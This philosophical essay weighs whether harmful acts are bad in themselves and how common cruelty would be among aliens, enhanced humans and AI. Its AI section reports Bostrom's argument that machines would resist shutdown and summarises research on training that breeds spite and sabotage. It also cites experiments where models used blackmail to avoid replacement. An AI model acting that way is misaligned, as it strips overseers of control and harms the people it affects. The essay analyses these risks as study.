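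Pereboom may be right that nobody deserves blame for anything. If he is, the rival view implies that the cruelty of the worst people in history added nothing to the badness of what their victims went through. On that view, if we proved that the universe is deterministic and that Pereboom is therefore right, we would learn that every past atrocity was less bad than we thought. But a torturer's delight in his victim's pain seems just as bad whether or not his choice was free in the sense that blame requires.

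Defenders of the rival view can say that by responsibility they mean only attributability, which is possible even in a deterministic universe. But if all that matters is what the act shows about the agent, their view becomes very similar to one that requires a bad attitude rather than responsibility.

### Does it require a bad attitude?

On this second rival view, a harmful act is bad in itself only because of the attitude behind it. McGinn, in *The Uniformity of Evil*, argues that animals do harm without evil motives or intentions. He thinks evil requires some intelligence, since people who do evil destroy good things precisely because they recognise them as good. This account is too narrow to cover everything that is bad in itself. The aliens burn the inhabited valley because they do not care about human lives, not because they recognise those lives as good, and Hurka's theory counts indifference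 to serious evils as a vice too.

An agent can have a bad attitude without having chosen it. In *Facing Evil*, Kekes argues that the main sources of evil are habitual, unchosen actions that come from defects of character. Like Knutsson, he thinks there can be badness without choice. But Kekes traces this badness to a person's character, and a shark's bite does not come from a flaw in the shark's character.

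An attitude can also be bad in itself when the agent is not responsible for it. Rowlands, whose theory Delon discusses in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, thinks that when the elephant Grace is distressed by a dying matriarch's condition, her distress is correct only if that condition really is bad, although she is not responsible for feeling it. By the same reasoning, if an orca enjoyed a seal's terror as terror, its pleasure would be mistaken about value, even if the orca could never know this. The orca's attitude would then be bad in itself, although nobody was to blame for it. The cat has no such attitude, because it does not seem to notice the mouse's distress.

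Knutsson can object that this view draws an arbitrary line. A man who has never understood that other people feel pain may wound dozens of them, and on this view, nothing about what he does is bad except their suffering. This is less strange than it sounds, because the wounds are as bad as those a murderer inflicts, and we would want to stop him just as urgently. We might also think his life is sad because he can never be close to anyone, but that would be true even if he had never hurt anybody.

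### Do only the victims count?

On the third rival view, a harmful act is bad only because of its effect on the victims' welfare. This view is simpler than the others, and its defenders do not need to explain why some harmful beings are different from hurricanes.

The victims-only view is narrower than the view that only welfare counts. The welfare view is compatible with Knutsson's usual claim, because he thinks that harming others lowers the harmer's own welfare. To disagree with him, a defender of the victims-only view must also deny that cruelty is bad for the agent who is cruel.

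The table shows what each view implies about whether the being's act is bad in itself, apart from what the victims suffer.

| Case | Knutsson | Responsibility needed | Bad attitude needed | Only victims count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | No, because it has no welfare | No | No | No |
| Cat | Yes, but less so because it does not understand | No, because it is not to blame | No, because it does not notice the mouse's distress | No |
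| Psychopath | Yes | Yes if Talbert is right that he is to blame, no if Nelkin is right | Yes, because he enjoys the widow's distress | No |
| Unconscious warehouse program | Not bad for the program, unclear for the world | No, because it grasps no moral reasons | No, because it has no view about injuries | No |
| Conscious warehouse agent | Yes, if it has welfare | Only if it can be to blame | Only if it understands the injury and dismisses it | No |
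| Aliens | Yes | Depends on whether they could learn to see human pain as a reason | Yes, because they treat human deaths as unimportant | No |
| Financier | Yes | Yes | Yes, because she wants her rival to suffer | No |

The view that requires a bad attitude seems the most convincing of the four to anyone who thinks the torture was worse than the storm. It counts the psychopath's cruelty as bad whether or not he is to blame. It also excludes the hurricane, the cat and the unconscious program, because none of them has any attitude to its victims' suffering. So Knutsson is probably right that an act can be bad in itself when nobody is responsible for it. But his further claim, that this is true of every harmful being with welfare, has much weaker support.

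The victims-only view remains a serious alternative, since Smart may be right that sadists repel us only because they usually do so much harm. It may also differ little from the other views in practice. Knutsson himself says that reducing extreme suffering is much more important than reducing, for example, the ignoring of harm.

### Capacity and the size of the disvalue

Knutsson says that harming others generally seems worse for a being the greater its harmful impact is, and perhaps less bad if it does not understand what it is doing. We can express these two ideas in a simple formula, though he does not use one himself. The disvalue D of a harmful act, apart from the harm to its victims, is

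D = k × H × (m + (1 − m) × u)

H is the amount of harm, and k is how bad it is to do a unit of harm compared with how bad it is to suffer one. The agent's understanding, u, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and m is the fraction of the disvalue that remains when the agent has no understanding. On Knutsson's view, m is greater than 0. Those who require a bad attitude think that m is 0 and that understanding is not enough without malice or indifference. On the victims-only view, k is 0.

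Suppose k is 0.1, m is 0.2, and murdering someone does 1,000 units of harm. If the murderer fully understands what he is doing, his act has a disvalue of 0.1 × 1,000 × 1 = 100. Suppose also that krill can suffer, that eating one does 0.001 units of harm, and that a blue whale eats ten million of them a day. The whale then does 10,000 units of harm a day. Since it understands nothing of what it is doing, the disvalue is 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.2 = 200 a day, so each day's feeding would be as bad for the whale as two murders would be for the murderer.

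Knutsson could reduce this figure because the whale has to eat to survive. But even if that made its feeding a hundred times less bad, the feeding would still be as bad as a murder every fifty days. He could deny that krill suffer, though many predators eat animals that clearly do. Or he could say that each additional victim adds less than the one before, but then he would have to qualify his claim that greater harm is worse for whoever causes it. It is simpler to conclude that m is 0, and that eating krill does not make a whale's life worse.

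Power appears in the formula only through the harm it makes possible. Two brothers, for example, might hate the same minority equally, but one commands an army and has thousands killed, while the other works as a caretaker and only dreams of doing so. The commander's life contains far more disvalue if disvalue depends on harm, but if it depends on attitudes, the two lives may be almost equally bad and differ only because of the deaths. Knutsson also counts dispositions to harm, so he would not call the caretaker's hatred innocent, but he would say that the commander is worse off because of what he did.

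Understanding affects the disvalue more directly. The financier's implant shows her how her rival feels as he tells his children they have to leave their home. An ordinary person who ruined him out of spite would enjoy his downfall without knowing most of this. If it is bad to enjoy someone's suffering, the financier's cruelty is worse, because she enjoys more of it. Her other abilities do not have this effect, so her cruelty would be no worse if the implant also made her better at chess.

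But greater understanding doesn't always make a harmful act worse in itself. The care-home manager who took the sympathy drug understood better than her colleague what cutting the night staff would do. On Knutsson's view, both managers harmed people, but only her colleague had the bad trait of not being pained by others' misery. Those who require a bad attitude would also judge her less harshly than him.

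Similarly, if the conscious warehouse agent learns what workers feel and dismisses it, the broken leg is the same injury as before, but the agent now acts with contempt. If it slows down near workers instead, this understanding has made it less harmful and perhaps given it some concern for them.

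## How common would harmful acts and traits be among aliens, enhanced humans and artificial minds?

Several philosophers expect our successors to be better than we are. Derek Parfit, whom Knutsson quotes, wrote in 2011 that people will soon be able to prevent most human suffering and transform themselves, and that their descendants might make the further future very good. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued in a 2016 newspaper article that humans should step aside if wiser, more peaceful and happier beings could replace them. He asked readers to imagine a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, though he guessed that genetically improved people would come before artificial intelligences.

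Knutsson doubts that such a future would be as good as it sounds. He describes three scenarios and asks which of his six kinds of bad acts and traits would be common in each.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, beings compete for scarce resources, and Knutsson mainly expects them to harm one another. He cites evidence from Earth, including a 2017 UNICEF report which found that about 300 million children aged two to four, three quarters of the world's total, regularly suffer violent discipline. He infers that life on other planets would also compete and do harm, and that even in a technologically advanced population, one group might exploit another because doing so is useful.

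In the second, people or other beings try to bring about a vast and supposedly wonderful future, for instance by colonising space. Anyone with such an ambitious and controversial aim needs power and money, and people often use harmful means to get them. Creating more beings also means more could suffer, and expansion could lead to war with another civilisation. Knutsson supposes that those pursuing this aim would do less to relieve existing suffering, think that happiness elsewhere can outweigh it, and not be very troubled by it.

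In the third, the wonderful future has arrived and its inhabitants live in peace. Knutsson suggests that they might still be willing to harm others to preserve that future. The universe is also so large that there is probably suffering somewhere else. If this doesn't trouble the inhabitants, they have the bad trait of not being pained by others' misery, and if it does, they suffer too.

| Scenario | What Knutsson expects | Support |
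|---|---|---|
| Competition | Much harm to others | Strong evidence on Earth, inference elsewhere |
| Building a vast future | Risk-taking, suffering enabled or ignored, optimism, little distress at others' misery, perhaps harm | Some experience of how people pursue power, conjecture about motives |
| The vast future once reached | Willingness to do harm, optimism, and either indifference or distress | Conjecture |

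Knutsson acknowledges that his argument becomes more speculative as it moves further into the future. His guess about motives in the second scenario is especially doubtful, because someone might want to settle other planets to help any animals suffering there. An optimist like Parfit will deny that his optimism is a bad trait. In the third scenario, much of the supposed badness lies in dispositions that nobody acts on. If Sidgwick is right, such dispositions have no value in themselves. A being that would gladly help distant victims does not seem callous just because thinking about them does not make it miserable.

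The first scenario has the best evidence, but much of it concerns wild animals. If a harmful act is bad in itself only when it expresses something like malice or indifference, most predation does not count. The more important question is then how many future beings will understand the suffering they cause and enjoy or dismiss it.

### What evolution suggests about aliens

Some scientists have proposed sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that complex life will evolve there. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), Gary O'Brien argues that this would probably do more harm than good if sentient animals evolved. He thinks wild animals on Earth suffer so much because of structural features of natural selection, so he expects suffering to be common on the new planet too. The same reasoning should apply to life that began elsewhere without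 our help.

But O'Brien's argument is about suffering, which need not result from anyone's bad act or trait. A chick that starves because its parents hatched more young than they could feed suffers as much as one that a rival kills. So his argument only partly supports Knutsson's pessimism about harmful acts.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2023), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under specific conditions. They find it plausible that aliens would share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind. Kracher (2006) similarly argues in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia* that the aliens free of original sin in C. S. Lewis's science fiction could not have evolved in our universe, at least as we currently understand its laws.

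Natural selection also favours cooperation in some circumstances. *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson, 1986) describes two ways this happens. An animal that makes sacrifices for its relatives helps spread the genes it shares with them, and unrelated animals can benefit by exchanging favours. Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that the communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and raise the most offspring, but he thought that animals' sympathy extends only to members of their own community. If alien evolution works the same way, we should expect creatures that treat members of their own community fairly well and care little about strangers, like the aliens who burn the inhabited valley. This is a reasonable guess, but all the evidence for it comes from life on Earth.

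### Would aliens think it wrong?

Darwin believed any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect was nearly as powerful as a human's. But he thought its sense of right and wrong could differ from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

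Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder solution. Darwin replied that he doubted it, since many human societies had resorted to killing baby girls. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the bees' brutality moral. But Darwin's example requires only that the bees would feel a duty to kill, whether or not they would be right.

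Michael Ruse addressed this question in his 1985 essay *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* A year later, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that human moral beliefs depend on the particular history of the human brain. They saw no evidence that any set of moral principles would best promote the survival of every civilised species on every planet. In Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, Ruse calls morality an invention of the genes. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees that human morality results from evolution but argues that aliens could not have a radically different morality.

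Even if Ruse and Wilson are right, alien morality could be gentler than ours, for example if the aliens' ancestors had never hunted. An alien could also follow a strange moral code without having a bad character. An intelligent bee might kill her brother with regret because she believed the hive would otherwise starve. She would do as much harm as a bee that enjoyed killing, but without malice. Aliens could therefore kill more often than humans do and still have fewer vices.

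### What would artificial minds want?

Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind could be even less like us than an alien. An evolved creature would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and might care about its reputation if it belonged to a social species, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

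A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover these facts and act on them. Bostrom replies that someone could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand morality. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers moral realism among four possible challenges. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

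The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it allows for brilliant minds that are either kind or cruel. It therefore undermines the hope that cleverer machines will automatically be kinder, but it provides no estimate of how many will be unkind.

Bostrom's second thesis, which is more relevant to how common harm would be, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. A machine that cares only about making paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it wishes them no harm. Almost any goal that leaves people out could lead a powerful machine to hurt them, whereas malice requires a goal specifically about their suffering. So if developers fail to control what powerful machines want, indifference is likely to be much more common than malice. Such indifference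 could be a vice if the machine understood what it was doing to people, and outwitting them might require understanding them well.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of AI research, is more optimistic. A forum essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, quotes his argument that AI systems don't need a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. But Bostrom's machine would not need such an instinct, because it would protect itself only to achieve its goal. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, models also tried to prevent their replacement, though they may have been playing a role.

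Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI systems will go through natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary of his argument in *The Selfish Machine* (2023), this will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Whether he is right depends on who or what does the selecting. If developers keep the systems that behave well, selection should favour good behaviour, but if systems spread by copying themselves, it will favour those best at spreading.

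### When training favours spite

Some training methods could make malice more likely. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes four ways an AI system might come to value harming others for its own sake.

An artificial system might become spiteful because spite can be useful in bargaining. If others know that an agent will accept losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands. This works only if they can tell that the agent is spiteful. In theoretical models where they can't, selection does not favour spiteful preferences. A system might also learn spite from human examples, since people often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Or it might generalise badly from its training. For example, agents might cooperate throughout training because each threatens to punish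 the others mercilessly if they don't. Since no agent ever carries out the threat, nothing in the training discourages excessive punishment.

Finally, developers may reward systems for doing better than others rather than for doing well. In the earlier game, sabotage lowers the saboteur's score by 2 and its victim's by 6. The next table shows how one act of sabotage changes the saboteur's score and its lead over its rivals' average score.

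| Competing programs | Change in own score | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +4 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | −1.3 |

If developers select programs by their own scores, sabotage is always a disadvantage. If they select programs by their lead over rivals, sabotage helps in groups of two or three but not in larger ones, because the uninjured rivals gain on both the saboteur and its victim. But if the saboteur could damage something that all its rivals depend on, lowering each rival's score by 6, its lead would grow by 4 in a group of any size. Sabotage is therefore most likely to be encouraged by contests between two programs or contests over a shared resource.

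A program that learns to sabotage its rivals may want only to win, or it may want them to lose. Selection acts on behaviour, so it does not distinguish between these motives. Macé and his co-authors worry about the second because a program with that motive might go on hurting others when there was nothing to win.

A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which PromptRiskDB reproduces in part, extends this concern to vengefulness, aggression and deception. It suggests that training could favour these traits if it judges systems by relative performance or gives them directly opposed objectives, such as controlling a limited resource. Both publications describe what might happen under certain conditions without measuring how often it does.

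There is also reason to think pure spite would be unusual. Macé and his co-authors say that a general wish to do others serious harm unconditionally is rare in humans, although a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Biologists use "spite" more narrowly, for harming others in a way that lastingly reduces one's own reproductive success, and *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes examples of this as extraordinarily rare. Competition usually produces creatures that hurt others to gain some advantage.

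### Reasons to expect less harm

One reason for optimism is that a civilisation may need cooperation to last. Species that can build spacecraft can probably also destroy themselves, so those that survive long enough to travel between stars may have learned restraint.

Cooperation can pay even for selfish agents if they expect to meet again. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes simulated agents that play a repeated game in which betraying a partner wins the most points at first but tends to make the partner retaliate. Suppose that betrayal earns T once, mutual cooperation earns R per round, and mutual hostility earns P per round. If a betrayed partner stays hostile for ever, cooperation is the better choice when the probability p of another round is at least

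p = (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cooperating is in the aliens' interest when p is at least 0.5. But if they were so powerful that they would still get 3 per round from a hostile humanity, the threshold would rise to 1, and attacking us would be in their interest unless further rounds were certain. The argument from cooperation therefore gives some reason to expect peace between equals, but little reason to expect the strong to spare the weak, whom some human societies enslaved for centuries.

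Which civilisations have the most inhabitants also matters. Hermida argues in *Natural Selection of Independently Originated Life Clades* that forms of life that spread widely are less likely to die out. If nine civilisations each stay on one planet and another settles a thousand, that one accounts for over 99% of inhabited planets. A few expansionist civilisations could therefore matter more than many modest ones. This makes the future look worse if Knutsson is right about the motives behind expansion, but better if expansion requires unusual cooperation.

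Another hope is that intelligent beings will come to agree about morality. A being that uses reason to correct its beliefs about planets might also notice that it has no good reason to count its own pain and ignore everyone else's. Kracher finds a version of this hope in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, whose aliens are both perfectly rational and benign. Bostrom's thesis shows only that such agreement is not guaranteed. Aliens who argue about morality among themselves may be more open to agreement than a machine with one fixed goal.

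Even complete agreement might not prevent disaster. In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Baum (2010) considers two civilisations that do not favour their own members. He finds that one might still destroy the other, or that both might race to commit suicide first, presumably because each thinks the other would make better use of the resources. Such civilisations could do enormous harm without being callous.

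The best reason for optimism about artificial minds is that their makers can influence their character. People have already shaped the instincts of domestic animals, which is why, as Darwin noted, a young shepherd dog delights in running round a flock but not in attacking it. Macé and his co-authors suggest that developers could reward systems for their own performance rather than their rank, use fewer games in which one side must lose, and remove examples of vindictive behaviour from the training data. They are not confident that these measures would work if developers had otherwise lost control of a system's goals. Bostrom says that even people who knew how to build a superintelligence might struggle to give it the goal they wanted.

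The same hope applies to enhanced humans, but they would start with human dispositions. Similarly, Bostrom says that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep the original person's motives after becoming more intelligent. Parents or clinics could choose kinder traits, but if children compete for a few good positions, some parents will prefer ruthlessness. That trait would help their child partly at other children's expense, much as sabotage helps a program in a contest for rank. Being able to choose traits therefore makes better beings possible, but how often people choose well depends on what they gain by it.

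People who have thought about this disagree about the likely overall result. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that aliens or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space in a worse way than humanity's descendants would. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* guesses that it would be good, on average, for humans to meet aliens one day. Neither guess is based on observations of aliens. It seems reasonable to expect some harmful indifference wherever powerful beings deal with weaker ones, but nobody knows enough to say whether most future minds will be callous.

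### Do good acts and traits count on the other side?

Even if Knutsson is right that bad acts and traits will be common, Bykvist's objection still applies, because good ones may be common too. Someone who had ignored both could then find that taking them into account makes the future look better. The result depends on how good or bad the acts and traits are, as well as how common they are. If there were fifty kind acts for every cruel one, and each cruel act had a value of −100, the total would be negative if each kind act had a value of +1 and positive if it had a value of +3.

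Knutsson's main reply is that living up to the ideal adds nothing good. This amounts to a claim about where zero lies on the scale, as some invented numbers show.

| Person | If kindness is good in itself | If the ideal is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | +10 | 0 |
| Ordinary decent person | +3 | −7 |
| Torturer | −10 | −20 |

Both columns rank the three people in the same order, with the same distances between them, so in both it would be better if the torturer became decent. The columns differ on whether adding more ordinary people improves the world, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about when they discuss a vast future population. To persuade an optimist, Knutsson needs a reason to put zero at the top of the scale.

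Kupfer's comparison of virtue with health does not supply one. A hermit who has never received a favour is neither ungrateful nor grateful. Gratitude seems to involve appreciating what someone has done, and many people think this appreciation is good. The title of Kupfer's article, *When the Badness of Vice Outweighs the Goodness of Virtue*, also suggests that virtue has some goodness of its own. So the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share Knutsson's pessimism.

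Knutsson's second reply is that no amount of kindness can counterbalance the most monstrous acts. Roger Crisp similarly argues in *Pessimism about the future* (2022) that some things, such as agonising torture, may be so bad that no amount of good can compensate for them, and that pessimism is therefore no less reasonable than optimism.

Crisp also discusses the spectrum problem, which arises for acts as well as pains. A long series of acts could begin with a massacre and end with a rude remark, with each act only slightly less bad than the one before. If no amount of kindness can counterbalance the massacre, but some amount can counterbalance the remark, then somewhere in the series an act that can't be counterbalanced is followed by an almost equally bad act that can. A defender of this view can answer that the boundary is vague, but it is still odd that such a small difference in badness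 should matter so much.

Even if Crisp's argument succeeded, it would also not help Knutsson much, because it concerns the victim's agony rather than the torturer's cruelty. Anyone who thinks nothing can compensate for the agony already has a reason for pessimism without counting the cruelty. Someone who thinks enough happiness could compensate for the agony is unlikely to think nothing could compensate for the cruelty, especially if she agrees with Hurka that the cruelty is less bad than the pain.

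The second reply also makes the three scenarios much less important. Knutsson says that the monstrous acts people already commit are enough to make the overall contribution of acts and traits negative. If he is right, the behaviour of aliens, enhanced humans and machines can affect how negative that contribution is but could not make it positive, even in a future full of Tännsjö's blissful robots.
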